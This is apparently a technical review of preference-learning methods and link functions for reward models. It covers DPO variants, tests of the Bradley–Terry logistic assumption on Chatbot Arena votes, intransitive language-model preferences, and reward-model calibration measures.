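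RSPO (ranking) compares pairs of comparisons. For a symmetric link, it maximizes how often $s_i + s_j$ is positive, where $s_i$ is the log-ratio of the recorded winner in comparison $i$ minus that of the recorded loser. The sum is positive if the policy agrees with one label by a gap of 2 and contradicts the other by a gap of 0.5, and negative if the gaps are swapped. The method therefore uses the relative sizes of the gaps without converting them into probabilities.

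RSPO needs no estimate of the curve, but its guarantee weakens faster than OSPO's as the policy class becomes more complex. In one case that Kallus works out, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO.

Counting positive sums gives no useful gradient, so the practical version, pairs-of-pairs DPO or PoP-DPO, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big).$$

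This replacement brings the logistic function back. If the index could take any value for each pair, the expected loss would be smallest when every index equaled the log-odds of the choice, as in DPO. Under a non-logistic link, those log-odds are not proportional to the reward gaps, so PoP-DPO can learn the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Kallus's convergence theorem covers the original counting objective, not the replacement.

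### Tests with simulated links

Kallus first tested the methods on a synthetic problem with 10 possible actions for each context, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 comparisons, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. A random neural network defined the rewards, and the trained policies had the same architecture, so they could represent the optimal policy, as the theory requires.

The simulated link was the average of two steep logistic curves, one shifted to the right by $s$ and the other to the left:

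$$P(A\succ B) = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(d-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(d+s)\big),$$

where $d$ is the score gap. At $s = 0$ the link is logistic, and as $s$ grows, its middle becomes flatter. A response that scores one point higher wins 98% of the time at $s = 0$ but only 56% at $s = 1.5$. At the larger shift, a gap of 2 still gives a 94% win rate, so annotators are almost indifferent between close responses and quite decisive about distant ones.

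Kallus rescaled every trained policy to a KL budget of 0.2 before comparing average rewards. An error that only changes the scale of the scores was therefore no disadvantage to DPO. The results at that budget were as follows:

| Method | Result as the link became less logistic |
|---|---|
| DPO | Good at $s = 0$, then increasingly worse |
| PoP-DPO | Some robustness to small departures, but also worse at larger ones |
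| PSPO | Lower reward than OSPO, but nearly constant |
| OSPO | The highest reward throughout |

These results support the two methods that estimate a curve and confirm that PoP-DPO remains sensitive to the link. But correcting the link cannot explain all of OSPO's lead, because OSPO also performed best at $s = 0$, where DPO's logistic curve was correct.

The language-model experiment used a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to write two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model scored the responses. Kallus rescaled the score gaps to have a standard deviation of 1 and simulated choices with a shifted-logistic link. The same reward model also scored the trained policies. The experiment used a KL budget of 0.5 and four repetitions.

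The methods performed similarly under the logistic link. As the link departed from logistic, DPO deteriorated, while PSPO, OSPO and PoP-DPO were more robust. PoP-DPO was the most stable of these three, and PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results than in the synthetic test.

Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. The default training run processed only 400 comparisons (25 optimizer updates of 16 each), and each evaluation used 64 prompts from the set that supplied the training data. The simulated link also omitted the synthetic version's factor of 4, so it departs less from the logistic. At a shift of 1.5, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.68 stays within two percentage points of the simulated link for gaps up to 3. Most of the change at that shift is therefore a change of scale, which calibration to a common KL budget should correct for DPO too.

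### Learning from the majority's choice

Reward gaps are unnecessary if the developer only needs to know which of two policies is better. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) builds a reinforcement-learning method on this idea. Each step changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, generates behavior from the old and new versions, and collects several judgments of which is better. If the majority prefers the new version, the policy moves in that direction; otherwise, it moves in the opposite direction.

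For small changes to the policy, the difference in average reward is positive when the random direction points partly along the gradient and negative when it points partly against it. Choosing the direction by the sign of this difference therefore moves the policy toward higher reward on average. The method doesn't use the size of the difference, so it never has to invert the link. The proof requires a link that is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero.

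A majority can still prefer the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose the new policy is 2 reward points better in 60% of comparisons and 4 points worse in the other 40%. Its average is 0.4 points lower, but under a logistic link it wins 53.6% of the judgments. Zhang and Ying reduce this risk by having judges compare the average quality of two batches of behavior. They acknowledge that people may not aggregate large batches accurately.

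Their convergence bound limits the expected size of the gradient at the policy the method returns. In simplified form, with $d$ parameters, episodes of length $H$, $T$ policy updates and $N$ judgments per update, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The derivative $F'(0)$ measures how well judges distinguish nearly equal behavior. The term $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in average reward that comparisons at the chosen batch size can reliably detect. Halving the middle term requires 16 times as many judgments per update. The factor $\sqrt d$ is also a serious obstacle for language models. It is about 300 times larger for Qwen3-0.6B than for the small networks in the experiments, because Qwen3-0.6B has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

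Those experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and synthetic judges with either a logistic or a linear link. Each policy update used one comparison. The table shows the final policy's average return (higher is better) for Sign-SZPO and three of the four baselines.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
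| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG is a similar method that assumes the logistic link and inverts it to estimate the size of the reward difference. As the theory predicts, it did slightly better than Sign-SZPO under the logistic link, but its performance dropped more when the link changed.

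The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because changing the link also changes how often judges choose the worse behavior. Part of any decline may therefore come from noisier labels rather than from assuming the wrong link. For example, the evolution strategy assumes no link and keeps whichever policy the judge prefers, yet its return on Hopper fell by 22% under the linear link.

### The limits of an unknown curve

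A flexible link does not account for noise that differs between pairs. Kallus assumes that one curve applies to every comparison, as do Zhang and Ying. No strictly increasing curve can fit the earlier example, in which a date is easy to check and a tone is hard to judge.

Kallus considers a weaker assumption that would allow this example. Each pair may have its own curve, provided that evenly matched responses split 50–50 and a better response wins more than half the time. The data then determine only which response in each pair is better. For a flexible network, this is not enough to recover the optimal policy, because many rewards with different gaps produce the same order. It can be enough for methods that need only the order, such as best-of-N sampling with a reward from the classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested. Kallus's guarantees therefore require all pairs to share one curve,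 although its shape can be unknown.

They also depend on realizability and on the range of the data. If the network cannot represent the optimal policy, the three methods may settle on different approximations, and Kallus leaves the analysis of the resulting errors to future work. The comparisons must cover the pairs of responses that the reference model would produce. Sampling both responses from that model ensures this, but comparisons from an older model may not.

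Training is also harder than with DPO. In the Qwen experiment, PSPO refitted its curve every 50 gradient steps, and OSPO kept up to 4,096 past comparisons for its regression. Both methods mixed the logistic function into the estimated curve with a 5% weight to avoid regions with almost no gradient. The developer must choose these settings, and the noisy results suggest that the choice matters. Estimating the curve also requires enough comparisons at every gap size, whereas an assumed link extends to gaps that are rare in the data.

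The evidence does not yet show that these methods would help with human annotators. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used invented preferences. Kallus simulated the judges, as did Zhang and Ying. Unlike the link in a simulation, the link behind real human choices is unknown. A developer could test the methods by collecting many judgments of every pair among several responses to each prompt and estimating the link from some of the prompts. If the estimated link predicted choices on the remaining prompts better than a rescaled logistic curve, the developer could then train DPO and OSPO on the same labels, calibrate both policies to the same KL budget, and have new annotators compare their responses.

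## Whether the logistic curve fits the choices people make

A method that estimates the link function can improve on DPO only if the logistic curve is noticeably wrong. Researchers can test the curve by checking whether the choice probabilities for several pairs are consistent with one another. They cannot plot those probabilities against score gaps, because nobody can observe the true scores.

### The triangle condition

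If $\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds of choosing A over B, the triangle condition for the logistic link is

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} = \ell_{AC} .$$

A set of $n$ responses has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs but only $n-1$ free score gaps, which leaves $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent conditions to test. Three responses give one condition, and 21 give 190.

Observed frequencies never satisfy the condition exactly. If annotators judge each of the three pairs $m$ times, the discrepancy $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} - \ell_{AC}$ has a standard error of about

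$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})} + \frac{1}{p_{BC}(1-p_{BC})} + \frac{1}{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}\right)} .$$

The table applies this formula to three alternatives from earlier sections. Its last column gives the number of judgments per pair at which the discrepancy is twice its standard error.

| True link | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Discrepancy | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
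| Probit | 75% | 91.1% | −0.13 | 5,200 |
| Straight line | 70% | 90% | −0.50 | 330 |
| Logistic with 10% flips | 82% | 89.0% | +0.94 | 110 |

The sign of the discrepancy helps identify the shape of the true link. The discrepancy is negative when the true link approaches certainty faster than the logistic curve, and positive when the true link levels off early, as it does when some labels are flipped.

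### What a failure can mean

A violation of the triangle condition could mean that the curve has the wrong shape, that the noise differs between pairs, or that no single score describes the preferences. Further checks can distinguish these explanations.

If only the curve is wrong, some other link will convert the choice rates into score differences that add up. A researcher can test this without guessing the link by comparing sets of three responses. Suppose annotators choose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, and A over C 90% of the time. Under any strictly increasing link, if they also choose D over E and E over F 70% of the time each, they must choose D over F 90% of the time. If they choose D over F only 80% of the time, no single curve fits both sets.

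Strong stochastic transitivity is a cruder check that needs only three responses compared in pairs. If most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. If this fails, as it does with Thurstone's hard-to-judge specimen, changing the curve will not help. Passing the check does not show that the logistic curve fits, since the chains that end at 90% and 80% both pass.

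Weak stochastic transitivity rules out only majority cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle. Noise that varies between pairs can violate strong stochastic transitivity without violating the weak form.

### The logistic and probit links on chatbot votes

Public leaderboards provide convenient data for these tests because visitors have compared some pairs of chatbots thousands of times. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) devised a test for any given link $F$ and applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena.

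The test splits the votes for each pair into two halves. It estimates the scores from one half and compares the model's predictions with the other half. If the model predicts that A beats B with probability $F$, and A wins $Z$ of the $k$ votes in the second half, the pair contributes

$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2F\,\frac{Z}{k} + F^2 .$$

For fixed $F$, the average value of this expression is $(p-F)^2$, the squared error of the prediction. The simpler formula $(Z/k - F)^2$ is too large on average because it also includes the sampling noise in $Z/k$. The test adds up the contributions from all pairs and rejects the model if the total exceeds a threshold. Makur and Singh set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 400 simulated sets of votes for which the model was true.

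Makur and Singh ranked the chatbots by how often they appeared in the data and tested the top 5, the top 7 and so on up to the top 21, each time with many random splits. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold under either link for small groups, compared with about 60% for 21 chatbots. They conclude that both models fit groups of about nine chatbots well and larger groups poorly.

Another explanation is that the test is more sensitive for larger groups. In the paper's theory, the smallest average error the test can detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$ for $n$ items with $k$ comparisons per pair. With equal numbers of votes per pair, going from 5 chatbots to 21 would roughly halve this error. The model could therefore be equally wrong for the small groups without the test detecting it. The splits also reuse the same votes, so the 60% figure does not mean that the test would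 reject the model on 60% of independent datasets.

The rejection does not show that the curve is wrong, either. Makur and Singh treated A against B and B against A as separate comparisons, depending on which response appeared first on the screen. Under both links, A must win equally often in either position. If visitors tend to favor the first response, that tendency counts as evidence against the model. The two links did give similar results, which suggests that replacing the logistic with the probit would not solve the problem.

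### Votes between related chatbots

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for a specific violation. Choice theorists have long argued that people compare two similar options on the few details in which they differ, which makes the better one win more often than its overall score implies. Chatbots come in families of similar models, so the researchers labeled each pair by how the two models are related before looking at any votes. They then fitted

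$$\ell_{AB} = k_{AB}\,(s_A - s_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores and the multiplier $k_{AB}$ depends only on the relation. Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1 by definition, and under Bradley–Terry all the others would be 1 too.

The main dataset holds 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. Without fitting any scores, the researchers also compared each pair's log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. This comparison applies the triangle condition to many triangles at once. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope relating the two quantities is 1.

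| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier (95% interval) | Slope, direct on implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 |
| Two sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 |
| Same laboratory, different generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | 0.99 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit with and without the three multipliers. If Bradley–Terry were true, the test statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. It was 177.6, or 104 after correcting for the extra variability of the votes.

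No single link can fit these votes, because the multipliers differ. At the same score gap, votes between two versions of one model are more lopsided than votes between two unrelated models. Thurstone's full equation can represent this difference as correlated noise. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between two versions.

The slope of 0.99 for unrelated pairs is some evidence for the logistic curve, but it does not test the curve's shape precisely. If the true link were a straight line, the log-odds implied by a shared opponent would be too small when that opponent lies between the two models in strength, and too large when it is weaker or stronger than both. These errors can offset each other in a slope averaged over many opponents.

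Most alternative explanations did not account for the pattern. Giving each model a separate score for each week, to allow for changes in the models and the voters, left the multipliers at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launch timing does not seem to be the cause. Counting each tie as half a win had a larger effect, lowering the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

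A newer release with 135,634 votes on 53 models showed an effect in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The three together differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), although there was too little data to establish each one separately. In this release, the similarity of the two models' wording predicted the effect so well that the family labels added almost nothing, though the labels still helped in the older data.

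The error is small in practice. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so correcting for family relations moved no model on the leaderboard by more than 8 rating points. When Bakshi and colleagues learned the multipliers from the older data and applied them to the newer release, the improvement in predicted win rates between related models was too small to distinguish from zero.

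Pairwise votes cannot test Luce's axiom for sets of three or more answers, so the researchers also used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together. If a chatbot's near-copy takes votes mainly from that chatbot, adding the copy should raise the odds that an unrelated chatbot beats the original. The log-odds rose by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39) when the two were versions of the same chatbot, and did not clearly change for other related chatbots. The effect was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). The human evidence against the axiom itself is therefore much weaker than the evidence from pairs.

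### Cycles in arena win rates

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) were designing an algorithm to find the best model cheaply, so they needed to know which assumptions about preferences hold in practice. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, they checked each assumption against observed win rates from Chatbot Arena for four tasks.

| Task | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity | One model beats all others |
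|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Image generation | No | No | Yes |
| Vision | No | No | Yes |

In the vision data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gharat and colleagues conclude that real preference data often violate transitivity.

These checks treat the estimated win rates as exact. In the cycle from the image-generation task, model B beat D in 52% of votes, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%. A 52% win rate is two standard errors above 50% only after 2,500 votes, and a 51% rate only after 10,000. Models B, C, D and E were almost equally strong. If four models are exactly equal, sampling noise produces at least one cycle among them 62.5% of the time.

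The same table is close to what Bradley–Terry predicts. A fit with one score for each of the eight image generators, weighting every pair equally, reproduces all 28 win rates to within 3 percentage points, with an average error of about 1 point. With roughly 1,000 votes per pair, sampling noise would produce errors of that size even if Bradley–Terry were exactly true. The observed win rates in a dataset can therefore violate every form of transitivity and still be consistent with a single score per model.

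Researchers who test for cycles usually assume transitivity unless the data contradict it. Tests on small datasets then seldom reject transitivity, whether or not it holds. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails unless the data contradict that. The test compares the likelihood of the observed votes with their highest likelihood under any probabilities that break the condition. It accepts transitivity at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 4.23.

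Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 55% of votes. The statistic passes the threshold once each pair has about 420 votes. If the win rates are all 52%, each pair needs about 2,600. In Toyoda's simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items, the test wrongly accepted transitivity close to 5% of the time in the least favorable case. The test requires the same number of votes for every pair, which leaderboards do not provide. A positive result would support the existence of a ranking but would not show whether the logistic curve fits.

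### The case against a single score

Some researchers would give up scores altogether. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to predict the probability that people prefer one response to another, instead of a score for each. The goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

A Bradley–Terry model can rank a response first even when annotators usually prefer another response to it. Suppose annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first, because A wins most often overall. Yet a language model that always produces A would lose 60% of comparisons to one that always produces C. A policy that produces A and B with probability 1/6 each, and C with probability 2/3, wins half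 of its comparisons on average against every response, so no policy can win more than half against it.

General preference models provide one way to represent such choices. They give each response several numbers instead of one. In a simple version, each response has a score $s$ and two further coordinates, $u$ and $v$, with

$$\ell_{AB} = s_A - s_B + u_A v_B - v_A u_B .$$

If all three responses have the same score and their coordinates are equally spaced around a circle, the extra terms produce a cycle of preferences. With a radius of 0.89, each response is preferred to the next at 2-to-1 odds. Setting the coordinates to zero restores Bradley–Terry, so the general model can always fit the training data at least as well as Bradley–Terry does.

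This position assumes the least of any in the debate, because it does not require majorities to be consistent. If strong cycles are common, a better link function or noise model cannot fix the reward.

The results on new data are less favorable to flexible models. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model with four parameters per chatbot to the Arena votes and measured its log loss on held-out votes. Plain Bradley–Terry had a loss of about 1.05 per vote. The flexible models they tried, including this one, reduced the loss by at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots absent from the training data. For close contests, correcting an error of about one percentage point in every predicted win rate would reduce the loss by 0.0002.

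By comparison, adding six parameters for family relations reduced the loss by 0.00096 on a random sample of votes. Nearly all of that gain came from predicting ties better. The Arena data thus contain some structure that a single score does not capture, but hardly any of it consists of cycles that a general preference model can learn and use.

Cycles among the other options also matter less in practice when one option beats every other more than half the time, because no policy can beat always choosing that option. All four tables that Gharat and colleagues examined had such a winner. In the image-generation data, model A beat each of the others in at least 60% of votes.

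Preferences among responses to a single prompt could still form cycles. A chatbot's overall win rate averages over thousands of prompts, so opposite cycles on different prompts can cancel out.

### Choices made by language models

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators. Violations of transitivity are easier to demonstrate in models than in people because a model can repeat the same comparison many times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items. The four tasks covered jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

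Researchers measured how far choice frequencies fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all triples of items. To see how large this shortfall would be by chance, they simulated choices from a model with one score per item and an increasing curve estimated from the data. The observed violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. When they repeated the test with the prompt wording and option order fixed, the difference was significant in every combination.

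GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out pairs better than a single one. But in several cases, including Gemma 3 12B on jokes, populations and half-lives, the mixture used only one ranking, so the inconsistencies there must have another source, such as noise correlated between items. The researchers say they cannot distinguish such noise from a mixture.

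Bakshi and colleagues also used language models to test Luce's axiom. Four AI judges made 138,400 choices among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the log-odds of choosing the remaining answer over A by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16). Within each prompt, the increase was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, so at least part of the apparent violation may come from combining prompts.

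These results matter for reward models trained on AI feedback. They are weak evidence about people, whose errors and disagreements have different causes.

### From whole models to single responses

Combining prompts is also the main limitation of the human evidence. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score for all prompts, while a reward model scores each response for its own prompt, so the triangle condition can fail for chatbots even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right for every prompt.

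Suppose chatbots A and B are related and C is not. On half of the prompts, the responses of A, B and C score 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and on the other half they score −1.5, −2.5 and 0. A always scores 1 point higher than B, so it wins 73.1% of their comparisons. A beats C 92.4% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 18.2% on the second, or 55.3% overall. By symmetry, C beats B 55.3% of the time. From these two results, the triangle condition implies that A should beat B only 60.5% of the time.

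The direct votes between the two related chatbots are more decisive than their other results imply, which is the pattern Bakshi and colleagues found. They tested this explanation by dividing prompts into 20 topics and giving each chatbot a separate score for each topic. The strengths of related chatbots did rise and fall together across topics, but the multipliers stayed above 1. Prompts within a topic still differ, so the test does not rule out the explanation.

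Bakshi and colleagues also studied a dataset of human choices between summaries, which comes closer to reward modeling. It covers 177,467 comparisons for 21,462 texts, nearly all Reddit posts, and the statistical model gives each summary its own quality. Comparisons of two summaries from the same language model had a multiplier of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons of a human summary with a model's. But separate fits gave 1.02 for the training data and 1.08 for the validation data, and both intervals included 1. Choices between more similar summaries were also less decisive, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

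Their other check on human preferences used MultiPref, which pairs responses from six models at random. The multiplier for two sizes of one model was 1.47, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.37. MultiPref also has only four judgments per pair of responses, far too few to test even one triangle.

A developer could avoid the need for so many repetitions by combining many triangles, even if annotators judge each pair only once. Take three responses to a prompt and have a different annotator judge each of the three pairs. The results can form a cycle in two directions, A over B over C over A or the reverse, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

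$$\frac{p_{AB}\;p_{BC}\,(1-p_{AC})}{(1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})\;p_{AC}} = e^{\,\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}-\ell_{AC}} .$$

Under Bradley–Terry this ratio is 1 for any three scores, so the two kinds of cycle should be equally common across prompts. The developer must decide which response to call A, B or C before seeing the judgments, for instance by ranking the responses with an existing reward model. Errors in that ranking would make the test less sensitive but not bias it against Bradley–Terry.

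If the true link were a straight line and every triangle had probabilities of 70%, 70% and 90%, the two kinds of cycle would occur 4.9% and 8.1% of the time. With three judgments per prompt, it would take about 500 prompts for that difference to be twice its standard error. Distinguishing the probit from the logistic in the same way would take about 8,500 prompts if the probabilities were 75%, 75% and 91.1%.

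## What a wrong link does to reward-model calibration

A reward model with the wrong link function may still rank responses correctly, but the logistic function will turn its score gaps into the wrong choice probabilities. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that annotators choose about 77% of the responses it gives a 77% chance of winning.

### Measuring calibration

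To make a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability, then plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) includes a plot of this kind for Anthropic's early reward models.

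Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big| ,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons. Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by adding a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

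The Brier score is the average of $(\hat p - z)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the prediction and $z$ is 1 or 0 depending on the recorded choice. If annotators choose the first response with probability $p$, the expected score for the pair is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the annotators' own randomness, so even a perfect model has a Brier score above zero.

Suppose annotators choose the better response 70% of the time on half of the pairs and 90% on the other half. Three models each identify the better response in every pair, so each agrees with 80% of the labels.

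| Model's predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 80% | 0 | 0.150 |
| 80% for every pair | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 92.7% and 99.9% (score gaps three times too wide) | 80% | 0.163 | 0.181 |

The second model has an ECE of zero although it is wrong by 10 percentage points on every pair. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can give a good score to a model that always predicts the average. With swapped copies in the test set, a model that predicted 50% for every pair would also have an ECE of zero.

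### Calibration to labels and to annotators' shares

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries, each judged by 22 annotators. The annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and all chose the same summary on the other. A model that predicted 75% for either summary in the first pair and 75% for the unanimous favorite in the second would match the combined frequency of 75%, but it would be 25 points away from the annotators' share on each pair.

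Calibration to single labels therefore does not guarantee calibration to the share of annotators who prefer each response. We can still use single labels to tell which of two models is closer to the shares on average, because $p(1-p)$ adds the same amount to both Brier scores. But that amount is unknown, so we can't tell how close either model is.

Adding annotators reduces the problem slowly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that measuring squared error against the share of $n$ annotators who prefer a response, rather than the true share $p$, adds $p(1-p)/n$ on average. With four annotators and a true share of 70%, a perfect model would appear to have an average squared error of 0.053, the same as missing by 23 percentage points.

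### The pattern a wrong curve leaves

Training with the Bradley–Terry loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, so a wrong link tends to make predicted probabilities too high for some pairs and too low for others. The table shows the best fit for three evenly spaced responses, with each pair compared equally often and the choice probabilities taken from the earlier examples.

| True link | A over B, and B over C: predicted (true) | A over C: predicted (true) | ECE |
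|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 75.6% (75.0%) | 90.5% (91.1%) | 0.006 |
| Straight line | 72.5% (70.0%) | 87.5% (90.0%) | 0.025 |
| Logistic with 10% flips | 78.2% (82.0%) | 92.8% (89.0%) | 0.038 |

With a linear link, the model is overconfident about close pairs and underconfident about distant ones. Label flips produce the opposite pattern. The errors are small in these examples but can grow when quality varies more.

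Even these errors may not show up in held-out data. A flexible model can match the choice probability of any pair that shares no responses with other pairs, whatever the true link. Suppose the straight-line link is the true one and a developer collects only the two neighboring comparisons, A against B and B against C. The model can predict 70% for both and appear perfectly calibrated on similar test data, but it will predict 84.5% for A over C when the true figure is 90%. Testing the link therefore requires comparisons across wider gaps than the training data contain, such as the best of many samples against a typical one.

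### Noise that varies between prompts

A wrong noise model can cause larger errors that are harder to see. Suppose the better response to every prompt scores 2 points above the other. On half of the prompts the noise has scale 1, and on the other half it has scale 3. Annotators choose the better response with probability

$$\sigma(2/1) = 0.88 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma(2/3) = 0.66 .$$

If the model predicts from the gap of 2 alone, its best prediction for both kinds of prompt is the average, 0.77. This is correct overall, but 11 points too low for the first kind and 11 points too high for the second. A reliability diagram groups comparisons by predicted probability, so it shows both kinds as a single point on the diagonal.

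Separate diagrams for the two kinds of prompt would reveal the error if the developer knew which prompts were which. Otherwise, a second label for each pair would help detect it. If every pair had a choice probability of 77%, two annotators would agree 64.7% of the time, but in this mixture they agree 67.1% of the time. With about 1,600 pairs labeled twice, that difference would be twice its standard error.

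A network that can identify the noisy prompts can instead learn a gap of 0.67 on them and 2 on the others, which gives the right probability in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model then fits, because noise that is constant within a prompt only changes the scale of that prompt's scores. But the same difference in quality now produces different score gaps on different prompts. If the noise also varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, even this solution can fail, because the gaps required between A and B and between B and C may not sum to the gap required between A and C.

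Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss of distinctions in trained reward models. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref, once with the majority choice for each pair and once with every annotator's choice as a separate example. They measured the average probability each model gave to the response it favored on two kinds of held-out pairs. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a published Bradley–Terry reward model.

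| Reward model | No annotator rejected the majority's choice | Majority declared a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority choices | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all choices | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Skywork assigned its preferred response an average probability of 76% on pairs that most annotators judged a tie. Part of this excess is unavoidable, because the response a model prefers always has a probability of at least 50%. Training on all choices reduced confidence on ties, but also on pairs where annotators agreed. Some reduction on those pairs is justified, because if 84% of annotators would prefer one response, four annotators will all choose it about half the time.

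The models also kept much of the gap between their rewards for two responses when annotators disagreed. In a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, the gap averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one score, which improved the detection of diverging preferences by 0.16 in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

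### Calibration and benchmark accuracy

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They excluded the category with several correct answers, which left prompts with four responses, one of them correct. For each prompt, they converted the four scores into the Plackett–Luce probability that each response was the best. They then pooled the probabilities for all positions and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins.

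Models with low ECE also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score and weakest for the mathematics and precise-instruction categories. Thies and colleagues suggest that in those two categories a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

The correlation is partly built into the measure. If a model always gives its top-ranked response 94% and each of the other three 2%, its ECE is 0.12 when the top-ranked response is correct 70% of the time and 0.045 when it is correct 85% of the time. The ECE improves only because accuracy does. A model that gave every response 25% would have a perfect ECE, even though its scores would not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

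As printed, the conversion formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores. Plackett–Luce requires the exponentials of Bradley–Terry scores, so the formula is correct only if the scores have already been exponentiated. RewardBench 2 also labels which answers are correct instead of recording what share of annotators preferred each one, so even a carefully computed ECE on it would not show whether a model reflects how divided people are.

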